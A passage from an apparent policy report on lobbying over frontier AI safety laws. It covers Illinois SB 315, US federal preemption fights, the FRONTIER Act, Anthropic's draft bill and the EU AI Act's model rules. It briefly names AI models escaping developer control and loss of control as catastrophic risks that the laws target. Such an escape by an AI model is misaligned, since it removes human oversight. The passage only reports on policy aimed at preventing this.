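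Copying everything except the audits from existing laws made SB 315 easier to pass. Large developers already had to meet most of its requirements in California and would soon have to in New York. OpenAI also had a strategic reason to want Illinois to join them. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. This explains support for the bill better than it explains why the audits survived, because the simplest way to make the three laws match would have been to delete the audits, as Kudon wanted.

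Concern about AI's capabilities had also grown, and audits are easier to defend when AI companies themselves describe the dangers. Anthropic had said that its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public, and members of Congress from both parties were asking about the risks. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told Illinois senators that three leading developers had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

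But the push for mandatory audits in Illinois began before the news about Mythos. Representative Daniel Didech, who later became SB 315's House sponsor, had proposed yearly audits in February 2025 in *Illinois House Bill HB3506* (2025). The Secure AI Project had also supported the audit bill from its first version. The news about Mythos may still have won votes for audits.

The support of OpenAI and Anthropic is probably the best explanation. Trade associations claimed that companies could not comply, but these two companies, which expected to have to comply, testified in favour of the bill. Legislators could then dismiss the technical objections without seeming hostile to the industry. According to Transformer, this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill. On the day the House voted, OpenAI also published its own governance framework, which it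 had designed to fit the three states' laws.

But this support was for a mild audit. Auditors will check companies against promises the companies write themselves, the companies can control how auditors handle their secrets, and the law does not ban dangerous releases. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have supported an audit that judged whether its safeguards were adequate. The unanimous House vote suggests that the bill might have passed without OpenAI's support, although legislators may have backed it so readily because the best-known developers were not objecting.

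Timing and the governor also helped the audits survive. Only two weeks passed between Edly-Allen's announcement and the House vote, so opponents had little time for the kind of advertising campaign they had run in New York. Pritzker could have returned the bill with proposed changes, but he signed it as it was. At the signing he warned against letting "a handful of actors" escape accountability, according to the Daily Herald. New York's governor had insisted on rewriting her state's bill in private before she would sign it.

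### Audit laws in other states

Michigan and Massachusetts were also considering frontier bills but had not passed one when Pritzker signed SB 315. Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in 2025, would also require yearly third-party audits. Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot programme in May 2026 for private organisations that assess AI systems.

California returned to auditing on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate and regulate "independent verification organisations", private bodies with the expertise and methods to evaluate AI risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and requires them to be objective and independent of the companies they assess. Neither law appears to restore the duty to hire an auditor, which was dropped from SB 53.

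The original version of SB 813, promoted by the nonprofit Fathom, would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models. This was a narrower version of the bargain in SB 3444, requiring outside certification instead of self-published documents.

The California laws could eventually supply the certified auditors that NetChoice said Illinois lacked, but probably not in time for the first audits. California has until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria for verification organisations, the same day that Illinois's audit duty begins. Illinois requires auditors to check whether a company has kept its promises, and a body that is good at evaluating a model's risks may not be the best one to do that.

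## Why has Congress passed neither a frontier safety law nor a ban on state laws?

Since 2025, companies have asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI, while safety groups have asked it to regulate frontier developers. By early December 2026, Congress had done neither. The ban on state laws came closer to passing. The House approved it in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but six weeks later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Under the main proposals of 2026, companies would accept federal duties in return for relief from state laws.

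### From licensing to preemption

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models, and that the agency should be able to revoke the license of a developer that broke its safety standards. IBM's representative at the hearing asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead. Microsoft endorsed licensing later that month. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline of a licensing law, but neither chamber voted on it.

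Supporting a licence committed these companies to little at the time, because Congress was nowhere near requiring one and no state was close to passing a frontier law. California's SB 1047 changed this in 2024. Its opponents said Congress should set the rules, which at that point was mainly an argument for California to do nothing.

In March 2025, after the Trump administration invited proposals for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked it to relieve companies of state rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google asked for national rules that would override state laws on frontier models. Two months later, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous, although he had proposed something close to that in 2023.

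Preemption also appealed to companies with different worries, who could all ask Congress for the same clause. A frontier developer wanted to avoid state safety laws, while a social media platform might care more about state rules on chatbots for children.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a clause to President Trump's main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. The Senate can pass a budget bill of this kind by a simple majority, so Republicans would not need Democratic votes. The House passed the bill, including the clause, on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

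The moratorium would have suspended state laws without putting any duties on developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote that it would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". California had not yet enacted SB 53, nor New York the RAISE Act, so at first the moratorium would mainly have suspended laws on other subjects, such as deepfakes and hiring. But it would also have made those two frontier laws unenforceable until 2035.

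Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the moratorium, the Financial Times reported in June. Andreessen Horowitz also supported it. The advocacy group Alliance for the Future thanked the House committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, in *Why We Need Federal Preemption on AI*, and later argued that conflicting state laws would burden small developers and enrich trial lawyers.

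Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times on 5 June that it was "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing so quickly. He asked Congress for a national transparency standard instead.

In the Senate, every clause of such a budget bill must concern federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband money, so a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws to get it. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on these rules, let the clause stay, as Alliance for the Future's *AI Jobs Are Growing. The Law Should Keep Up* reported with approval. A state could in principle have refused the money, but the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, concluded that either chamber's version would have blocked most AI laws in any state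 it applied to.

The opposition included many Republicans. An opinion article on Fox News noted that 40 state attorneys general from both parties had signed a letter against the House clause, which they feared would wipe out "carefully tailored laws" against particular harms from AI. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also asked Congress to remove it. Child-safety groups feared losing state laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes, and musicians and other performers feared losing a 2024 Tennessee law against AI imitations of a person's voice.

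Republican leaders needed the votes of at least 50 of their 53 senators. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was among those with doubts. She had long worked on children's online safety, and her state is home to much of the music industry. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws protecting children and artists, provided those laws did not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI. Opponents said companies would use this condition to challenge the laws the deal was meant to preserve.

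Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, then proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate agreed early on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

Opposition to the moratorium was smaller than the margin suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove it, because supporters had nothing to gain from a losing vote after the deal collapsed. The moratorium failed because it threatened laws that Republican states had passed and wanted to keep. Most of the people who defeated it were defending children, consumers or artists, and few had campaigned on catastrophic risk. Its defeat also helped the frontier bills then before the California and New York legislatures.

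### What the White House could do without Congress

The campaign for preemption continued after the defeat. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the administration's AI Action Plan, published later in July, endorsed a more limited form of preemption. Carnegie expected large technology companies to keep pressing for preemption. In November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state ones (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

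Supporters of preemption considered adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. But that bill, unlike the budget bill, needs 60 Senate votes to end debate. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed because industry and its opponents might not find a deal they could all accept. Congress passed the defence bill without preemption.

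Trump signed his executive order on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order cannot override a state law, and only Congress could pass the ban on state laws that the companies wanted, so the order also directed the President's advisers to draft legislation.

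In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to create a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in an opinion article on ArcaMax. The framework also covered energy, job training and copyright.

The politics changed in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and described the model's unusual ability to carry out cyberattacks. Until then, according to Bullock, the administration had dismissed most concerns about AI and national security. In early June Trump ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test the cyber capabilities of frontier models before release.

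On 12 June the administration went much further, using export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of similar capability. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock argued that the government had improvised with powers designed for other purposes and had given the company no due process. The episode gave safety advocates a new reason to want a federal law that gave the government a dependable power to stop a dangerous model, and gave developers a new reason to want one that limited how officials could use that power.

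### A trade in the House

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and said the Mythos announcement had persuaded her. They released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, with two more members from each party. Bullock described the bill as an exchange in which Obernolte accepted real duties on developers and Trahan accepted broad preemption.

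The duties resembled California's, but a federal agency could have made them stricter over time. The draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, $100 million a year and the power to license outside auditors. Commerce could also have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which California has no power to do. Bullock pointed out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms, and the state can do little about it.

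The draft allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation. But Bullock found that the draft did not make clear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate, and that it protected employees only if they reported a violation of federal law.

The main dispute was over preemption. The draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the state frontier laws and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Some commentators thought it would override few other state laws.

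Bullock expected judges to read the clause more broadly, because they usually consider what a state law does, not only how the state describes it. He cited a Supreme Court case about California's ban on selling certain pork. The court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law prevented the state from doing. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state law about chatbots for children if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

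Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the existing minimum of state protections into a federal maximum. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the preemption clause.

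Within seven weeks, on 23 July, the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which kept the frontier safety provisions and left out most of the rest. The sponsors narrowed preemption and strengthened the auditing and reporting rules in response to comments, according to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the incident reports. The bill would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*.

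Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill would determine which companies it covers by how much they spend on AI research and development (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That could include companies with little revenue, which the state laws mostly exempt.

Bullock now called the measure "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the sponsors of SB 53, thought it meaningfully better than the June draft. Trahan's office chose which endorsements to publish, but Bullock's change of view is still informative. He had objected to the breadth of preemption, not preemption itself, and he supported the bill once its sponsors narrowed that provision.

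The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on auditing, also asked that state laws remain in force until the federal replacements were ready. An agency can take years to write rules, so if preemption began at once, Illinois could lose its audits in 2028 before any federal audit had started.

### How the proposals compare

In September senators were working on a bill that would create a duty of care. The state laws mostly require a developer to publish a plan and keep to it. Under the Senate draft, a company would have to design its models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, regardless of what it had promised in its plan.

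John Thune, the majority leader, led the talks with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to Stan. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have to block a model or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts on testing. Cantwell publicly raised concerns on 9 September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, predicted a "rocky road" but still called the bill the most likely to advance that year.

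Anthropic was meanwhile circulating a draft of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. The table compares the four texts.

| Proposal | Duty on developers | Power to block a model | Audits or evaluators | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June) | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | No clear power, even if an auditor finds safeguards inadequate | Auditors licensed by a federal agency | State laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years |
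| FRONTIER Act (House, July) | Similar duties, scaled to the developer's size | Commerce Secretary may suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed verifiers | Narrower; covers state frontier safety laws |
| Senate draft (September) | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risk | Government may block a release; the company may challenge this in court | Negotiators disagree over who runs the tests | Yes, but no published text |
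| Anthropic's draft (October) | Outside evaluation of models and safety practices; security rules | Commerce must first obtain a court order | Evaluators register but need no licence | State rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports; state orders suspending models |

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend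 on the results.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) made the fullest case against Anthropic's draft. He compared it with the FRONTIER Act and objected first that evaluators could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Bullock had made the same criticism of the Illinois law, which also doesn't require evaluators to be licensed. Illinois lacks the staff to run a licensing system, but the federal government could build one, so Anthropic's draft could have avoided this weakness.

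Hashim's second objection was to the court procedure. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a federal judge, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge who had already found an imminent risk of mass deaths would probably weigh that harm heavily anyway. Delay is the more serious problem, because the model could stay in use while the department prepared and argued its case.

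There is a reasonable argument for involving a court, since the government forced Fable 5 off the market in June with no hearing, and a company should be able to contest such an order. The Senate draft would allow that by letting the government act first and the company sue afterwards. Anthropic's draft would make the government sue first, which would protect the developer more but the public less if the danger is real.

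The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and bar other federal agencies and officials from suspending one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Calvin therefore thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law. That is plausible, although existing law is largely untested on this point.

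Hashim also found the draft too rigid. Under it, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human researchers as early as 2027. A company that expects such rapid change has little reason to want a statute whose rules an agency cannot update.

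Hashim did credit the draft with good rules on company security, and he thought it covered escaped models and the automation of AI research better than the FRONTIER Act. He and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic feared government action against itself more than a government too weak to act against anyone. The company's experience in June makes this fear understandable, but it also means that the draft reflected one developer's dispute with one administration.

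Anthropic at first defended the text. A spokesperson told Politico that it set out "sensible policies" from a framework the company had promoted since June. After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

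Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a law based on five principles, including independent evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, and limits on how fast AI could take over its own development. He wrote that any federal bill should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to exceed it "in most areas" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also said that obeying such a law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

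A federal floor works like the federal minimum wage, which states may raise but not lower. House plans that month would also have kept stronger state laws in force. Amodei's position is very different from the October draft, but an essay commits a company to less than bill text does. The phrase "most areas" allows exceptions, and negotiators won't know how large they are until Anthropic proposes new wording.

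### Where the other companies stand

OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, preemption of state laws in 2025, and, in 2026, matching state laws that would lead to a national standard. In September, Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on slowing AI development, which called for governments and industry to manage the pace together. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the public should let the industry regulate itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

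A company commits itself to very little by welcoming an essay. Trahan's office collected endorsements of the FRONTIER Act from safety groups, policy researchers and organisations that promote auditing, but none from a frontier developer. The developers did not necessarily oppose the bill, and some may have been waiting for the Senate's text. In Illinois, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic had testified for a particular bill.

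Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are on record mainly as supporters of preemption. Their position on the 2025 moratorium, which contained no federal duties, is the clearest evidence of what they would accept.

### What the lobbying totals show

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Lobbying firms reported a record $37.2 million of this in the fourth quarter, up 38% from a year earlier. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, and OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the largest increases.

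These figures show that companies cared more about federal AI policy than before, but they do not show what the companies wanted. They can include lobbying on chip exports, data centres, copyright and government contracts, and they combine spending by Anthropic and Meta, which were on opposite sides of the moratorium.

The outcomes do not match lobbying spending either. Companies spent a record amount in 2025, but the Senate rejected their main request. They may have had more success in discouraging Congress from imposing duties on them, but there is rarely evidence of who stopped a bill that never left committee.

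### Why neither side has won alone

Blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one. A company that opposes safety duties needs only one committee chair to delay them or 41 senators to refuse to end debate. But preempting state laws also takes an act of Congress, so it faces the same obstacles. Supporters of preemption tried to avoid them by using a budget bill, but that failed. They then turned to an executive order, which could not preempt state laws. They still needed Democratic votes, and Democrats had no reason to give up state laws without getting something in return.

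Safety advocates could get states to impose safety duties, but only the federal government has the staff to license auditors and the classified information needed for some tests. To pass a federal law, advocates needed Republican votes and the President's signature, and Republicans wanted preemption of state laws in return.

A trade has been difficult because it can hurt groups that get nothing in return. Broad preemption threatens state child-safety laws, and Bullock pointed out that the Great American AI Act offered child-safety groups nothing in exchange. The FRONTIER Act reduced this problem by not preempting those laws. That probably made it less valuable to platforms such as Meta, which have more to fear from child-safety laws than from frontier safety laws.

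Both sides could also manage without a deal. The three state frontier laws are mild and nearly identical, so developers can comply with all of them at little extra cost, and safety groups can ask other states to go further. A strict new state law would make companies more eager to bargain, and another order like the one against Fable 5 might too.

It is harder to say how far lobbying kept federal duties from passing. Congress passes few major laws of any kind, and the strongest frontier bill was less than five months old in early December. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action by September. The Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

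The FRONTIER Act will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats, who won both houses in November's midterm elections, could then ask for stronger duties than Trahan obtained. They would still need Trump's signature and most likely some Republican votes in the Senate, and preemption is the most obvious concession they could offer in return.

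## What did lobbying change in the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models?

The European Union adopted binding duties for the most capable AI models in 2024, more than a year before any American state did. Companies and three large member governments tried to keep such duties out of the AI Act. They failed, but the final text limited the demanding duties to a few models and left most of the detail to a voluntary code. Later lobbying helped delay other parts of the act but not its rules on models, which the European Commission began to enforce in August 2026.

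### The two tiers

The act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own products. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is in the upper tier.

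The upper tier consists of models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this tier. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters would exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The provider of a model that exceeds it must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has very many users.

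Providers in the upper tier must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, whereas California's SB 53 allows $1 million per violation.

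### Were general-purpose systems high-risk?

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI by use, with strict requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. In 2022 member governments began to discuss extending some of these requirements to general-purpose systems that someone might use for a high-risk purpose.

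American companies objected. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022 and later obtained by TIME magazine, OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." Google and Microsoft also argued that the duties should fall on whoever used a model for a high-risk purpose. Trade associations led by BSA, a software lobby that includes Microsoft, made a joint appeal in September, and the US government sent European officials similar objections in October.

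A developer cannot foresee every use of its model, as the companies argued. But a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, so it may be unable to fix a fault that came from the original model. More than fifty researchers and organisations made this argument in an April 2023 public letter organised by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

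The governments' common position of December 2022 was a compromise that applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. The requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them, and a provider could avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions. ChatGPT had appeared a week earlier, and its popularity soon made it harder to argue that the law should not regulate such models.

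The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28. As the companies had wanted, the text did not classify general-purpose systems as high-risk, and TIME found that it included several amendments OpenAI had proposed. However, the Parliament added separate duties, such as reducing foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, for "foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models. In May, Altman had said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

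The best figures on access to officials come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence. Its November 2023 report, *Byte by byte*, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had disclosed that year. Companies and trade associations took part in 84, civil society groups in twelve, and academics in one. The report also found that 66% of the AI meetings reported by members of the Parliament that year were with corporate interests. The group has an interest in showing that industry dominates, but anyone can check the official disclosures it used. The figures show that access was unequal, but they don't show how it affected the rules. The Parliament added duties for foundation models that same year, even though most of the AI meetings its members reported were with business.

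### France, Germany and Italy propose self-regulation

By October 2023 negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments were moving towards two tiers of duties, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. In November France, Germany and Italy rejected this approach. Their joint paper, which Reuters reported on 18 November, called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities and limits. They would face no penalties at first, though the governments could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the code. The three governments argued that the risks came from how people applied AI, not from the technology itself.

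Two young companies had been arguing much the same. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, was developing models that anyone could download. Its adviser Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022 and held shares in the company, warned that the act could kill Mistral. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared a model to a programming language, which nobody bans just because some people use it to write malware. The comparison is weak, because a programming language does not give its user expert help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. Mensch argued more convincingly that heavy paperwork would favour large companies that could afford it.

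Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company, also wanted the law to regulate uses rather than models. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, had good access to the German government, and its investors included Bosch, SAP and the retail group Schwarz. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, publicly took a similar position.

These two companies were probably more persuasive than Google or Microsoft could have been, because they gave governments a domestic reason to oppose the rules. France and Germany wanted European alternatives to American AI and did not want to regulate them before they had grown. Because the governments had their own reasons to oppose the rules, it is hard to say how far the companies changed their minds. President Emmanuel Macron had his own plans to make France a centre for AI, and he kept criticising the rules after negotiators had agreed on them.

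European businesses were divided. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, wanted duties on the largest models because its members would otherwise be responsible for faults they could not fix. Researchers and safety groups, including the Future of Life Institute, also campaigned against the joint paper. The institute had lobbied since the early drafts to bring general-purpose systems into the act.

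### What the final negotiation conceded

The Parliament refused to accept self-regulation alone, and the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. The table compares the act with the Parliament's position and the three governments' paper.

| Issue | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic documentation | Required for all foundation models | Model cards, under a code of conduct | Required for all general-purpose models, with exemptions for open-source ones |
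| Assessing and reducing risks | Required for all foundation models | Left to the code | Required only above 10^25 operations or after designation |
| Outside experts | Suggested as one way to test models | Not required | Not required; developers may test models themselves |
| Role of codes | Minor | Replace legal duties | One way to show compliance with legal duties |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines, starting a year after the duties |

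The most important concession was narrowing the risk duties, which the Parliament would have applied to every foundation model. The Commission explained that the threshold of 10^25 training operations would capture the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Mistral and Aleph Alpha therefore had little reason to worry about these duties when the negotiators agreed on the threshold. Mistral's advantage was temporary, because Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

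The three governments also got a code, but not the kind they had asked for. A company that refuses to sign the EU's code must still meet the act's duties and show the Commission how it does so, or the Commission can fine it. France considered organising a group of countries to block the deal, but all the member governments endorsed it in February 2024, and the Parliament approved it in March by 523 votes to 46.

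The narrower scope had other causes besides lobbying. A threshold let a small regulator concentrate on a few companies, and the negotiators wanted an agreement before the European elections of June 2024. But the Parliament's lead negotiators had preferred broader duties, and the opposition of the EU's three largest economies is the most likely reason they settled for less.

### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

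On 26 February 2024, between those two approvals, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Microsoft would offer Mistral's newest model, Mistral Large, to its cloud customers and invest €15 million in the company. Mistral did not release the new model for download, although it had presented itself as a defender of open models during the negotiations.

Several members of the Parliament felt misled. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the act, wrote that "European regulators have been played" and suggested that the talk of European champions had been a front for American companies. The Commission said it would look at the deal. Corporate Europe Observatory's March report, *Trojan horses*, made a similar accusation.

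The accusation goes further than the evidence, because no public document shows that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. Investors had valued Mistral at about €2 billion in December, so Microsoft's €15 million would buy less than 1% of it. Mistral also had its own reasons to oppose the duties, and it needed a partner with computing power because it had little itself. But the deal undermined the argument that sparing Mistral would make Europe less dependent on American technology companies.

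### Who had access to the Code of Practice

In September 2024 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code of Practice. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed California's SB 1047. Nearly a thousand companies, academics, civil society groups and others signed up to comment on the drafts.

Participants did not all have the same access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, reported in April 2025 that model developers had been invited to separate workshops with the chairs. Other participants mostly took part in large online meetings, where they submitted written questions and voted on one another's. The AI Office could cite the act in its defense, since under it model providers may be invited to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society groups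 "may support the process". It is also reasonable to ask companies whether the tests they will run are feasible. But the workshops gave developers a chance to answer objections and suggest compromises that a group submitting one of hundreds of written comments did not have.

The US government lobbied too. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code.

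### How outside evaluation became weaker

The act does not specify who must evaluate a model, and one of its explanatory recitals allows either internal or external testing. The code's third draft, published in March 2025, would have required developers to obtain an independent external assessment of an upper-tier model's systemic risks, including evaluations of the model, before releasing it.

The final version of 10 July requires only the evaluations to be external. An outside team might test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, for example, but the developer alone would judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A developer can skip external evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the full process. It can also release a model without external evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance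 with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none, as long as it takes the extra uncertainty into account.

The second exception addresses a problem, because few organisations can do this work. It also gives developers little reason to make the job attractive, and a company that offers low pay, a short deadline and limited access to the model may well find nobody. But the code lists the qualifications evaluators need, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to question a developer's search. The public record does not show which company asked for which of these changes, though developers had argued in general that the code should not go further than the act.

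Members of the Parliament who had negotiated the act were more upset that the third draft made it optional for developers to consider several risks, including large-scale discrimination. The final code requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code became narrower but still covers the risks that American frontier bills address.

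### Who signed, and why Meta refused

Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code, as did most of the large American developers. The main Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not among the first signatories. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that the company would sign but was still worried that the act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. He said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The second objection has some basis, because the code requires external evaluation and the act does not. But signing was voluntary, and a company that preferred to test its models internally could try to persuade the Commission that this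 was enough. Legal uncertainty is a weaker reason for refusing, because a company that signs has a clearer idea of what the Commission expects than one that doesn't.

Meta may also have had a practical reason, though Kaplan did not give it. The code calls for developers to monitor how their models behave after release. Meta had released its Llama models for anyone to download, and monitoring is much harder when a model is running on other people's computers.

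### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

On 3 July 2025, a week before the code came out, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that there would be no pause, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August as planned.

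The campaign then had more success with the rules on high-risk systems. In September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had become a guide to EU policy, called for a delay. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Macron did the same in November. On 19 November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the act. More than a hundred civil society groups had opposed the wider omnibus plans.

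The European Parliament and the governments agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. Parliament passed it in the final vote by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The governments approved it on 29 June. The table shows the main dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
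| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
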